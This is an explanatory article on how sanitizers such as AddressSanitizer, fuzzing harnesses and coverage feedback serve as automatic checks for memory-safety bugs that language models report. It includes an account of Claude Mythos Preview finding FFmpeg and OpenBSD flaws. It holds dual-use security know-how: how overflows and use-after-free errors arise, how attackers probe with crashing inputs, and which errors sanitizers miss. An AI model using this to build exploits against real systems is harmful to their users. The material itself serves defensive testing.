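# Crash detection and sanitizers as cheap verifiers for AI vulnerability search

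## Memory errors and what it means to check a finding automatically

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not, such as the bytes past the end of an array or a block it has already freed. Language models now find such bugs in large numbers in operating systems, browsers and other widely used software, partly because a computer can check a proposed bug with very little help. It runs the program on a chosen input, and within seconds the program either finishes normally or crashes. A crash here means any abnormal end, whether the operating system, a failed assertion (a test the programmers wrote into the code) or a sanitizer caused it. A sanitizer is a set of checks that a compiler adds to a program so that it stops and reports when a given kind of error occurs.

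### Two errors in C

The following C function copies a name into an array with room for eight bytes and prints a greeting.

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[8];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The `strcpy` call copies bytes until it reaches the zero byte that ends the name, and nothing limits it to the size of `buf`. "Alexandra" takes ten bytes (nine letters and the closing zero), so the last two are written past the end of the array. This is called a buffer overflow. The next function contains a use-after-free.

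```c
int last_score(void) {
    int *score = malloc(sizeof *score);
    *score = 42;
    free(score);
    return *score;
}
```

Here `malloc` reserves a block of memory, `free` releases it, and the last line reads it after its release. In a larger program, other code may already be using that block for its own data.

A C compiler will build both functions, at most with a warning. A pointer in C is little more than a memory address, with no record of the block's length or whether the block is still in use. C++ has the same kind of pointer. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency, explains that both languages leave the necessary checks to the programmer. It lists several related mistakes, including freeing the same block twice and using a variable before giving it a value.

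The effect of the error depends on what is nearby in memory. If the two stray bytes of "Alexandra" fall into unused padding, the program prints its greeting and exits as usual. If they fall on another variable, that variable silently changes. A much longer name may overwrite memory that the program needs to keep running, which usually makes it crash.

### Why so much software still contains them

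Java and Python prevent both errors by checking every array access while the program runs and by freeing a block only when nothing refers to it. Those checks slow the program down, and automatic memory management gives programmers less control over timing. Speed and control are both hard to give up in an operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), an account of Google's experience with its phone operating system, lists C, C++ and Rust as the languages that offer the control such work requires. Browsers and media libraries also need speed, because they process large amounts of data while a user waits.

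Rust is the newest of the three. It does much of its memory checking when the program is compiled, so the finished program loses little speed. According to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, no language combined the speed of C and C++ with built-in memory safety until a few years ago. Programmers had already written several decades' worth of C code by then.

Replacing that code is slow. The NSA cites the cost of retraining programmers and the mistakes they make while learning. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive remedy, but the guide it announces says that other languages "remain practical necessities" in some cases, as quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*. AI may speed up the conversion. Google's security team used it to rewrite giflib, a C library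 for reading GIF images, in Rust, though the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

Android is the best-documented case of a large system moving away from these errors. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, as developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. In 2025 the share fell below 20%. The older code remains, however, and Vander Stoep puts its historical density at about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, against 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure comes from a single bug in about five million lines, which the team caught before release. Even if the true Rust density were a hundred times higher, the density in C and C++ would still be about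 50 times greater.

Rust does not remove the problem altogether. It lets programmers mark stretches of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for the memory handling there. Rust's standard library depends on such code. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) describes how a Microsoft team found memory-safety bugs in that library with an AI-powered scanner.

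### Why they matter for security

An attacker can choose the input to software that reads files or network traffic from strangers, including input that no honest user would send. According to the NSA, the attacker usually tries many odd inputs until one crashes the program, then studies the code to work out what a more carefully built input could do. In the worst case, that input could give the attacker control of the machine. Microsoft said in 2019 that memory-safety issues accounted for 70% of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018, and Google found a similar share in its Chrome browser.

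Memory errors are less prominent in other rankings. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), from the US non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, counts the kinds of weakness behind flaws that attackers have used. Command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command, came first with 20 flaws. Use-after-free came second with 14, out-of-bounds writes third with 12, and functions that don't check the caller's identity fourth with 11. Command injection and missing identity checks need not cause a crash. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), out-of-bounds writes rank fifth, behind three kinds of web flaw and missing authorization. Even a perfect crash check would therefore catch only some of the flaws attackers use.

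### Three claims that a bug report can make

"There is a bug here" can mean that the code looks wrong, that the program misbehaves on a particular input, or that an attacker can profit from it. People often confuse these claims. A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service uses to decode media files, helps to distinguish them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw without human help after the initial prompt.

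The flaw is in the decoder for the H.264 video format, which divides each frame into slices. A table records which slice each block of pixels belongs to. Its entries have 16 bits, so they can't exceed 65,535, but the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits, and the code sets no limit on it. The table also uses 65,535 to mean that a block belongs to no slice. Without running the code, a careful reader could claim that this design looks wrong. That claim would have been correct from 2003, when the marker was introduced, but the design became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code.

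Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame. In a frame with 65,536 of them, the last one is numbered 65,535, and the decoder treats an empty position as part of that slice, writes outside its memory and crashes. The crash shows that the decoder misbehaves on this input, but not whether an attacker could gain anything from it. The flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this into a working exploit, meaning a way to use the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have.

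Someone can defend the first claim by reading source code. The second needs one run of the program, and the third depends on facts outside the program, such as whether an attacker can deliver the input and what defences stand in the way. For some software, a crash alone helps an attacker. The same model found a way to crash any machine running the OpenBSD operating system that answers ordinary internet connections, and repeated crashes can take a company's network down.

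Security tools have long been divided into static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis examines source code without running it. It can cover the whole program, but the NSA warns that even the best static tools miss many memory errors and usually raise many false alarms. Dynamic analysis checks the program as it runs. It raises false alarms at a much lower rate, but it covers only the code that a given run reaches.

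### Oracles and verifiers

In software testing, an oracle is the rule that decides from a program's run whether a bug occurred. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) surveys fuzzing, which is running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. It defines a bug oracle as a program that determines whether a given run violates a specific security policy. The policy of early fuzzers was simply that the program must not crash.

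Good oracles are scarce because judging an output normally requires knowing what the correct output would have been. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to decide. Memory errors can be checked without knowing the correct output, because no program should read a block of memory it has freed. The same rule applies to a video decoder and a web browser, and nobody has to specify what either should do. Most other rules apply to only one program. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of testing tools, found that most of them rely on general signals such as crashes, which miss a bypassed login or a flaw in business logic. To catch those, a tester needs the program's own invariants, the often unwritten rules it should always obey, which the section on logic flaws covers.

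Crashes alone don't reveal every memory error, because the overflow in `greet` may do no visible damage. The Android near-miss was an overflow in an image library. There, the memory allocator had placed forbidden zones called guard pages around certain blocks, which turned silent corruption into what Vander Stoep calls "a noisy crash". Sanitizers apply this idea far more widely. AddressSanitizer (ASan), the most widely used sanitizer for C and C++, keeps a separate record, called shadow memory, of which bytes the program may access.

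A verifier is the whole automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed finding. It builds the program, runs it on the proposed input and applies the oracle. An input, or a series of steps if one input is not enough, is a proof of vulnerability if it triggers the flaw when run. Despite its name, it proves only that the program misbehaves, not that an attacker could gain anything from the flaw.

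With a verifier, a search can generate many candidate answers, most of them wrong, and keep those the verifier accepts. The usual measure of the results is precision, the share of reported findings that are real. Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, who confirmed every one, a precision of 100%. Carlini and colleagues credit tools like AddressSanitizer, which they say "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Precision does not count missed bugs, so a search can have perfect precision and still miss most of the bugs in the code.

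### What makes a verifier cheap

Suppose a language model reports that `greet` may overflow `buf` if an attacker controls `name`. Someone then has to find every call to the function and check whether earlier code already limits the length of the name. This can take an hour, and a false report may read as fluently as a true one. Suppose the model instead produces an input file. If AddressSanitizer stops the full program when it opens that file and reports the line of the bad write, people can confirm the error without trusting or even reading the model's reasoning.

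Running code does not always remove the need for human review. In an earlier project, Anthropic had an AI agent write tests for general properties that popular Python libraries should satisfy. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs, and staff carefully reviewed each one before reporting any. A failed test of this kind shows that the library broke a rule the agent wrote, so a person must still decide whether the rule was right.

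A cheap verifier is automatic, fast, repeatable, harmless to run and hard to satisfy by accident. No person has to judge each candidate, and a model can try an input and revise its guess many times in an afternoon. The check also gives the same answer later on someone else's machine, which a maintainer needs before fixing anything. Some memory errors are hard to reproduce this way because they appear only when two parts of a program happen to act in a particular order. The check is harmless when it runs on a private copy of the software. Carlini and colleagues put that copy in a container cut off from the internet, where a failed attempt uses only computing time and a successful one breaks nothing that anyone uses.

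The last property matters more as the number of attempts grows, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are real bugs, *s* the share of real bugs that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of false candidates that it accepts. Then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are real, and a check accepts 90 of those. If it also accepts one in twenty false candidates, it lets through 495 false reports, and precision is about 15%. If it accepts only one in ten thousand, it lets through about one, and precision is about 99%. An error rate of one in twenty is respectable for a human reviewer, but when 99 of every 100 candidates are false, false reports outnumber real bugs by more than five to one. AddressSanitizer reports almost nothing when a program touches only its own memory, which keeps the false-acceptance rate *f* very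 low. The verifier can still accept false candidates in other ways, for instance when a crash comes from badly written test code and not from the software under test, and a search that makes thousands of attempts is likely to run into any such gap.

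## How sanitizers detect memory errors

When "Alexandra" overflows the eight-byte array in `greet`, an ordinary build usually keeps running. The processor and operating system protect memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and stop a program only when it accesses a page it may not use. The two bytes written past the end of the array almost always lie on a page the program may use. The read in `last_score` usually succeeds too, because `free` keeps most released blocks for later requests instead of returning their pages to the operating system.

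One Linux kernel test requests 13 bytes of memory and writes 16. The kernel allocates this memory from 16-byte slots, so the three extra bytes fall into unused space at the end of the slot and damage nothing. KASAN, the kernel's counterpart to ASan, still reported the write (Linaro test log, 2025).

Even when an illegal access causes a crash, the crash may come much later, in unrelated code that uses the damaged value. Gurfinkel's lecture slides *Automated Test-Case Generation* (2020) describe "do not crash" as a rule that is easy to check but often uninformative or too late.

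Before ASan, programmers had tools that caught only some memory errors. Electric Fence and similar tools gave each block of memory its own page with a guard page after it, which used a lot of memory. *AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 paper by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues at Google that describes ASan's design, reports that one such tool, Duma, ran out of memory on 12 of 18 benchmark programs. Valgrind adds its checks to the compiled program as it runs, which makes the program about 20 times slower, and it still can't detect most overflows of local and global variables.

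### The AddressSanitizer algorithm

With ASan, the compiler adds a check before each instruction that reads or writes memory, and a run-time library keeps the records that the checks use. A programmer turns both on with one compiler option. According to the slides *AddressSanitizer/ThreadSanitizer for Linux Kernel and userspace* (Serebryany and Vyukov, 2013), Google released ASan in May 2011, and in November 2011 it became part of LLVM, the open-source project behind the Clang compiler.

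ASan keeps these records in shadow memory, which has one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. One byte is enough because allocators place blocks at addresses divisible by eight, so the usable bytes in a partly usable group of eight come first. Each group therefore has only nine possible states. ASan stores 0 if all eight bytes are usable, *k* if only the first *k* are (for *k* from 1 to 7), and a negative number if none are. Different negative numbers indicate different reasons, such as the program having freed the memory.

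To find the shadow byte for an address, the check divides the address by eight, drops the remainder and adds a fixed offset:

shadow address = ⌊address / 8⌋ + offset.

A processor can compute the location of an address's shadow byte with a shift and an addition. Each check then needs only one extra memory read, which accounts for much of ASan's speed.

ASan leaves gaps between objects because a small overflow would otherwise land in the next object, where these records show that access is legal. Its version of `malloc` surrounds each block with redzones, which are strips of extra memory marked as unusable. The default redzone in 2012 was 128 bytes. *Tech-ASan* (2025) gives the current range as 16 to 2,048 bytes, depending on the size of the block. The compiler also puts redzones around local and global variables. A function marks the redzones of its local variables when it starts and clears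 the marks before it returns, since other functions will reuse the same memory.

A use-after-free accesses an address inside the old block, so redzones don't catch it. To detect these errors, ASan's version of `free` marks the whole block as unusable and puts it in a quarantine, a queue that holds 256 MB by default. `malloc` can't reuse the block until newer entries push it out of the queue. Until then, the block's shadow bytes are negative, so ASan reports any checked access to it.

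Programs also call library code that the programmer has not recompiled, such as the `strcpy` in `greet`. ASan's library replaces many common functions with its own versions, which check the whole range of bytes before copying anything.

### A worked example

Suppose a program asks for 13 bytes and receives a block at address 4,096. (Real addresses are much larger, but the arithmetic is the same.) The block fills the eight-byte group at 4,096 and the first five bytes of the group at 4,104. The shadow bytes for these groups, at offset + 512 and offset + 513, hold 0 and 5. The shadow bytes from offset + 514 onwards hold −6, ASan's code for a heap redzone. Reports print these values in hexadecimal as `00`, `05` and `fa`.

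Before an access of one, two or four bytes, the program reads the shadow byte *k* and stops with a report if

*k* ≠ 0 and (address mod 8) + size > *k*.

A one-byte access at index 13 of the block uses address 4,109. Dividing the address by eight leaves a remainder of 5, and adding the one-byte access size gives 6. ASan reports the access because 6 is greater than the shadow byte's value of 5. The same test is correct for other accesses near the end of the block.

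| Access | Shadow byte *k* | (address mod 8) + size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes at index 4 | 0 | not needed | allowed |
| 1 byte at index 12 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | allowed |
| 1 byte at index 13 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | reported |
| 4 bytes at index 12 | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | reported |
| 1 byte at index 16 | −6 | 0 + 1 = 1 | reported |

When the program frees the block, ASan sets both shadow bytes to −3 (`fd`), so every access to the block fails the test, even one at index 0. The test for an eight-byte access is simply whether the shadow byte is 0. The kernel log from Linaro shows the same pattern, with shadow bytes `00 05 fc fc` for the 13-byte block and the memory after it. KASAN uses `fc` to mark a redzone.

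The test has a small gap because it assumes that a four-byte access starts at an address divisible by four, and likewise for other sizes. A four-byte write at index 6 of an eight-byte block covers indices 6 to 9, so it runs two bytes past the end. The check reads only the first group's shadow byte, which is 0, so the write is allowed. Serebryany and colleagues left this gap open because every fix they considered slowed down ordinary accesses. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) that the gap was still there in Clang 15.

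### Reading a report

Running `last_score` compiled with ASan and without optimisation produces a report like the one below. The addresses are illustrative, and the listing omits some fields.

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-use-after-free on address 0x602000000010
READ of size 4 at 0x602000000010 thread T0
    #0 in last_score score.c:5
    #1 in main score.c:9
0x602000000010 is located 0 bytes inside of
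    4-byte region [0x602000000010,0x602000000014)
freed by thread T0 here:
    #0 in free
    #1 in last_score score.c:4
previously allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in last_score score.c:2
Shadow bytes around the buggy address:
    fa fa[fd]fa fa fa
```

The top line gives the kind of error and the address involved. The line below it describes the access, a read of four bytes (the size of an `int`) by thread T0, the program's main thread. The numbered lines are the call stack, with the most recent function first. The read happened at line 5 of `score.c`, inside `last_score`, which `main` had called from line 9.

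The report then locates the address relative to the nearest known block. Here the address is the first byte of a four-byte block. For an overflow, this line would give the distance past the end of the block. Two more call stacks follow, for the calls that freed and allocated the block. ASan can print them because its versions of `malloc` and `free` record the call stack each time they run. Together, the three stacks show that line 5 reads the block that line 4 freed. In the last line, the brackets mark the shadow byte that failed the check. Its value, `fd`, means freed memory, and the `fa` bytes on either side are redzones.

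The error name is the least reliable part of an ASan report, though the access is illegal even when the name is wrong. ASan infers the name mainly from the shadow byte, so it reports an access through a stray pointer into a freed block as "heap-use-after-free" even if the program never held a pointer to that block. The Linux documentation, *Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)*, likewise calls KASAN's error titles "best-effort".

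After the first error, ASan ends the program with a non-zero exit code, which a script can test without reading the report. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation explains that ASan stops this early because later reports may be misleading once a program has corrupted its memory. KASAN by default prints its report and lets the kernel continue, so an automatic check has to search the kernel log or set an option that halts the kernel on the first error.

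### What it costs and what it found first

Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% and 3.37 times the normal memory use on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of C and C++ benchmarks. They had switched off the quarantine and the recording of call stacks, so the overhead would be somewhat higher in a normal run. In *PTSan*, Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon (2026) measured a slowdown of 117.4% and 3.33 times the normal memory use on the newer SPEC CPU 2017 programs. LLVM puts the typical running time at twice the normal one.

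The increase in memory use varies widely around the average. In the 2012 measurements, memory use rose by only 40% for one program but from 17 MB to 371 MB for another. The increase is proportionally largest for small programs, which limits how many copies a tester can run side by side on one machine. The slowdown is less of a problem. Tests take twice as long as normal, but a processor can still complete about ten times as many as it would with Valgrind.

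In May 2011, Google began using ASan to test Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Over the next ten months, ASan detected more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium and the libraries it uses. Of these, 210 were uses of freed heap memory (the memory that `malloc` manages), 73 were overflows of heap blocks, and only 15 were overflows of local or global variables. Most of the reports came from existing unit tests and from fuzzing. The unit tests show ASan's value more clearly, because a test can pass in an ordinary build despite making an illegal memory access. ASan also found three memory errors in the SPEC CPU2006 programs, which engineers had used for years to compare the speed of computers.

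### The other sanitizers

ASan's shadow memory records whether the program may access a byte, but not whether the byte has been initialized or whether another thread is changing it at the same time. Other tools detect these errors.

| Tool | What it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | access outside an object or after its release | reading `*score` after `free(score)` |
| MemorySanitizer | use of memory that has no assigned value | an `if` that tests a variable nobody has set |
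| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | operations for which the C or C++ standard defines no result | adding 1 to the largest possible `int` |
| ThreadSanitizer | data races | two threads changing one counter without a lock |
| KASAN | ASan's kinds of error inside the Linux kernel | a driver writing past the end of its buffer |
| Hardware memory tagging | access through a pointer whose tag differs from the memory's tag | an old pointer reaching a block that has since received a new tag |

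MemorySanitizer needs a more detailed record of memory than ASan because programs often copy memory they have only partly initialized, which is harmless as long as nothing depends on the uninitialized part. The tool therefore tracks whether each bit has been initialized and copies that record along with the data, so copying alone doesn't trigger a report. Stepanov and Serebryany report in *MemorySanitizer* that programs take 2.5 times as long to run and use twice as much memory with the tool.

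UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer often catches the arithmetic mistake that comes before a memory error. If the calculation of a buffer's size overflows, the buffer may be too small for its contents. *Revelio* (2026), which presents an AI agent for finding memory-safety bugs, cites reports from all three sanitizers as concrete, reproducible evidence.

Data races explain some hard-to-reproduce bugs. If one thread frees a block while another is using it, ASan can report a use-after-free only in runs where the free comes first. ThreadSanitizer instead looks for missing synchronization between the threads. Clang can't combine ASan, MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer in one build, so testing a program with all three requires compiling and running the tests three times.

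KASAN has three modes. The generic mode works much like ASan, with the same shadow encoding and a quarantine. In the other two, the allocator gives each new block a random tag, a small number that it attaches to the memory and also writes into unused bits of the pointer. Every access checks that the two tags match and triggers a report if they don't. The compiler adds this check in one mode, while the processor performs it in the other using Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, with overhead low enough for devices in everyday use. ASan is unsuitable for such devices because of its overhead and because, the LLVM project warns, its run-time library may make the finished program less secure.

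Arm's hardware tags have 16 possible values, so two blocks sometimes receive the same tag, and a stray access from one to the other then passes the check. ASan's marks do not depend on chance in this way. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) ran each of 7,182 faulty test programs 500 times because a tag-based tool may detect an error in one run and miss it in the next. A verifier built on tags would need to run a candidate repeatedly before rejecting it.

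### Errors that ASan misses by design

ASan checks whether an address is usable, but not whether the pointer should be accessing it. It catches an overflow that proceeds byte by byte, because the overflow has to cross the redzone. An access that jumps further can skip the redzone and land in another live object, which ASan misses because the shadow bytes mark that memory as addressable. For example, if a program allocates 100 bytes and then writes to index 500, the write may fall inside the next block.

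Davis and colleagues describe a recent case in ImageMagick, a widely used image library. Under certain conditions, it enlarged a buffer by too little and then wrote at a position the input could control. In their test, the write landed in another live object, and ASan did not report it.

To measure what sanitizers miss, Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, built a tool that generates small programs with one memory bug each, covering 232 combinations of bug type, memory region and kind of access. ASan detected 54.25% of the spatial errors (accesses outside an object) and 83.3% of the temporal ones (uses after release and faulty releases). None of the 16 sanitizers they tested caught every bug. When Davis and colleagues ran the same suite, ASan caught 70 of the 90 overflows that run continuously past the end of an object, but only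 18 of the 72 that jump over the adjacent memory. Every combination counts equally in these figures, however common it is in practice, so they do not measure the share of overflows that ASan misses in real software.

An overflow inside a single structure also escapes. Take this record for a user account:

```c
struct user {
    char name[8];
    int is_admin;
};
```

If the program copies "Alexandra" into the 8-byte field `name`, the last letter and the terminating zero byte spill into the next field, `is_admin`. `is_admin` is no longer zero, so the program may treat the user as an administrator. ASan reports nothing, because both fields belong to one object. It can't put a redzone between them, since many programs rely on the exact layout of their structures. *SoK* (2018), a survey of sanitizers, found the same limit in every tool that relies on redzones or guard pages.

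A program with its own memory allocator creates a similar problem on a larger scale. It requests one large block from `malloc` and hands out pieces of it to its own functions. ASan records the whole block as a single live object, so it doesn't report overflows from one piece into the next. Trail of Bits notes that developers can fix this by adding calls that mark for ASan which pieces are in use.

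ASan can miss a use-after-free error once the freed block leaves quarantine. Suppose a program frees a 1 MB block, allocates and frees another 256 MB, and then allocates 1 MB again. The new block may occupy the old address, and ASan then marks that memory as usable. *LiteRSan* (2025) points out that ASan can then no longer detect an access through an older pointer to the same address. A long-running program that allocates heavily can reach this point quickly.

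A larger quarantine or wider redzones would narrow these gaps but use more memory. Serebryany and colleagues tried larger settings on Chromium and found no additional bugs. Their result covers only the tests they ran on one program, and an attacker can choose inputs that cause the accesses ordinary tests rarely produce.

To catch an access that jumps into a different live object, a sanitizer must check the pointer as well as the address. PTSan, built by Davis and colleagues, writes an object number into the top 16 bits of each pointer and looks up that object's bounds at every access. It detected all 126 test cases of this kind. It slowed programs by 57.2%, about half of ASan's slowdown on the same machine, and used only 1.4% more memory than an ordinary build. However, 16 bits can number only about 65,000 live objects. Seven of the 17 SPEC programs exceeded that limit, and three of them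 needed more than two million numbers, so some of their objects had to share numbers and lost protection. PTSan also misses overflows inside one structure, and its developers have not yet tested how well it finds unknown bugs in real software.

### Why false reports are rare

According to Microsoft's documentation, shadow memory starts as all zeros, so ASan treats memory as usable until something marks it otherwise. The marked areas are mainly redzones, which the program never requested, and freed blocks, which it has given up. A correct C program touches neither, so *f* in the precision formula stays low. But this approach also lowers *s*, the share of real bugs that the check accepts, because ASan doesn't report bad accesses to unmarked memory. A search that makes thousands of attempts can tolerate this, since another input may still expose a bug that one run missed.

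Early versions of ASan raised some false alarms. Compilers sometimes speed up a program by reading four bytes together when the source code asks for only two. If the object was three bytes long, the fourth byte lay in the redzone, and ASan reported an error the programmer had not made. Serebryany and colleagues partly disabled this optimisation in ASan builds. Some low-level code also reads across the boundaries between local variables on purpose. Developers can exempt functions that do this from checking, and Chromium needed only one exemption. The current LLVM documentation advises anyone who suspects a false alarm to "look again; most likely it is a true positive!"

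The known exceptions come mostly from programs that are only partly compiled with ASan. One example involves the C++ vector, a list that reserves spare room so that it can grow. Code compiled with ASan marks the spare room as off limits and moves the boundary whenever the list grows. If code compiled without ASan adds an element to the same list, the boundary doesn't move, and the next legitimate read of that element triggers a report. A verifier that compiles the software under test with ASan but links it to ordinary copies of other C++ libraries can produce such reports repeatedly. Its builder can avoid them by compiling all the C++ code with ASan or by turning off the check on spare room, which has its own setting.

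## What a fuzzing harness and coverage feedback add

A sanitizer checks only code that runs, so a tester needs an input that makes the program reach the faulty code in a state that triggers the fault. For much code, someone must first write a harness to deliver inputs.

### A harness for a parsing library

A tester can run a command-line image converter on one file after another, but a library is a collection of functions that another program has to call. A harness is a program that calls them. The one below tests an imaginary image-decoding library and is written in the form that the fuzzer libFuzzer expects.

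```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct decoder *d = decoder_new();
    if (d == NULL) return 0;
    decoder_set_max_pixels(d, 1000000);
    decoder_read(d, data, size);
    decoder_free(d);
    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer calls this function over and over, each time with a different array of bytes. One compiler option adds both libFuzzer and ASan to the build, so an illegal access stops the run and libFuzzer writes the responsible input to a file.

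Writing even this short harness requires choosing where the input enters. `decoder_read` is a sensible entry point because applications pass it files from strangers. An internal function that decodes a single row would be quicker to test, but it may rely on `decoder_read` having already checked the image's width. The harness must also follow the library's setup rules, which here means creating a decoder before using it.

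The remaining decision is which values the attacker controls. In this harness, only `data` and `size` vary. An attacker can choose the contents of an image, but the application's programmer sets the pixel limit, so the harness fixes it. If the fuzzer also varied the limit, it might produce crashes that no attacker could cause. But fixing the limit leaves any code that runs only under other settings untested.

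*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, a 2026 paper, says that a harness must handle the library's errors without crashing and free every resource it allocates. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation explains that all runs share one process, so anything left over from one run can affect the next. It also says a harness should accept any input, even an empty one, avoid random behaviour, and run fast.

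### From random input to continuous fuzzing

The word "fuzz" comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, in which Barton Miller had students feed random input to Unix utilities. They crashed between 25% and 33% of the utilities they tested. A program failed the test if it crashed or hung.

Random bytes rarely get far into a program that expects a structured file. Later fuzzers therefore altered valid files or built new ones from a description of the format. Many of these tools still chose each input without regard to what the program had done with earlier ones.

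American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, popularized fuzzing guided by feedback from the running program. In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and used it to fuzz a program that reads JPEG images. The program rejected the file because of its first two bytes, but AFL eventually turned it into valid JPEG images.

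Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously for free. Five months later, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By August 2023 it covered more than 1,000 projects and had helped their developers fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities.

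### How coverage feedback steers the search

The following function crashes only if its input starts with "bad!". The call to `abort` stands in for a memory error.

```c
void check(const char *s) {
    if (s[0] == 'b')
        if (s[1] == 'a')
            if (s[2] == 'd')
                if (s[3] == '!')
                    abort();
}
```

A crash check returns the same result for "zzzz" and "bad?", although "bad?" is only one character away from a crash. A search that relies on crashes alone therefore can't use near misses to guide it. Coverage, the record of which code has run, distinguishes the two inputs because "bad?" reaches the fourth condition, while "zzzz" stops at the first.

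To record coverage, the compiler adds a few instructions at each branch of the program. In AFL's version, these instructions count how often the program jumps from one block of code to another and store the counts in a 64 KB table. The fuzzer then repeats a short loop:

1. Pick an input from the queue of saved inputs, which may start with nothing but an empty file.
2. Change it slightly, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a few bytes.
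3. Run the program on the changed input and read the table.
4. If the program crashed, save the input as a finding. If it made a jump that no earlier input caused, add the input to the queue. Otherwise, discard it.

AFL also keeps an input if the number of times it triggers a jump already recorded falls in a new range. Running a loop twice instead of once counts as new, but running it 102 times instead of 101 does not, because both counts fall in the same range.

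In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) use the "bad!" function to work out how much this loop saves. Only one of the 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possible four-byte strings causes the crash, so a fuzzer that guesses at random needs about that many attempts on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes about 50 days.

Suppose the fuzzer starts with "good", and each mutation replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value. A mutation has a 1/4 chance of picking the first byte and a 1/256 chance of changing it to "b", so about one in 1,024 produces "bood". This input reaches the second condition for the first time, so the fuzzer saves it and mutates it too. Getting from "bood" to "baod" takes another 1,024 attempts on average, as does each of the two remaining steps.

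| Saved input | Next input needed | Chance per mutation | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | bood | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| bood | baod | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| baod | badd | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| badd | bad! | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |

The total is 4,096 attempts, or about four seconds. For *n* bytes checked one after another, blind guessing takes 256ⁿ attempts on average, while the search with feedback takes *n* steps of 256*n* attempts each:

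expected attempts with feedback = 256*n*².

With eight bytes, blind guessing at the same speed would take more than 500 million years, and the search with feedback about 16 seconds.

These figures assume that the fuzzer always mutates the input that has got furthest. A real fuzzer divides its time among many saved inputs without knowing which will lead to new code. If it makes 65,536 attempts on each one before moving on, the four-byte example takes 262,144 attempts. In a ten-minute test of AFL on a real program, Böhme and colleagues found that 30% of the paths through the code received a single input each, while 10% received between 1,000 and 100,000. Their modified version, AFLFast, which shifts effort towards the rarely used paths, exposed three vulnerabilities that AFL missed in eight 24-hour runs and found six others about seven times faster.

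A log in the libFuzzer documentation shows the same process in a run against a test function that crashes on "HI!". libFuzzer reached new code at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the crash came soon after input 1,832. Guessing three bytes at random would take nearly 17 million attempts on average. libFuzzer had help beyond coverage feedback, because by default it also guides its mutations with the values that the program compares.

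If `check` compared all four bytes with "bad!" in one instruction, every wrong guess would follow the same path, so coverage would show no progress until the fuzzer guessed the whole string. The course notes *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* describe the same problem with checksums. Testers can split such a comparison into single bytes or remove the check from the test build. libFuzzer also has an optional mode that counts how many bits differ between the two compared values and treats each new count as new coverage. This lets the fuzzer detect partial progress, but it can halve the speed and make the collection of saved inputs several times larger.

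Even full coverage doesn't guarantee that a fuzzer will trigger a bug. "Alex" and "Alexandra" run the same lines of `greet`, but only the longer name overflows the array. Coverage feedback can lead the fuzzer to the function, but finding the bug then depends on a mutation that happens to make the name long enough, and on ASan to report the overflow.

### Harnesses written by language models

Coverage feedback can't lead a fuzzer to code that the harness has no way of calling. Google (2023) estimated that OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30% of an average project's code, and identified adding harnesses as the most effective way to increase that share. Writing them takes time and knowledge of the project, and many maintainers are volunteers.

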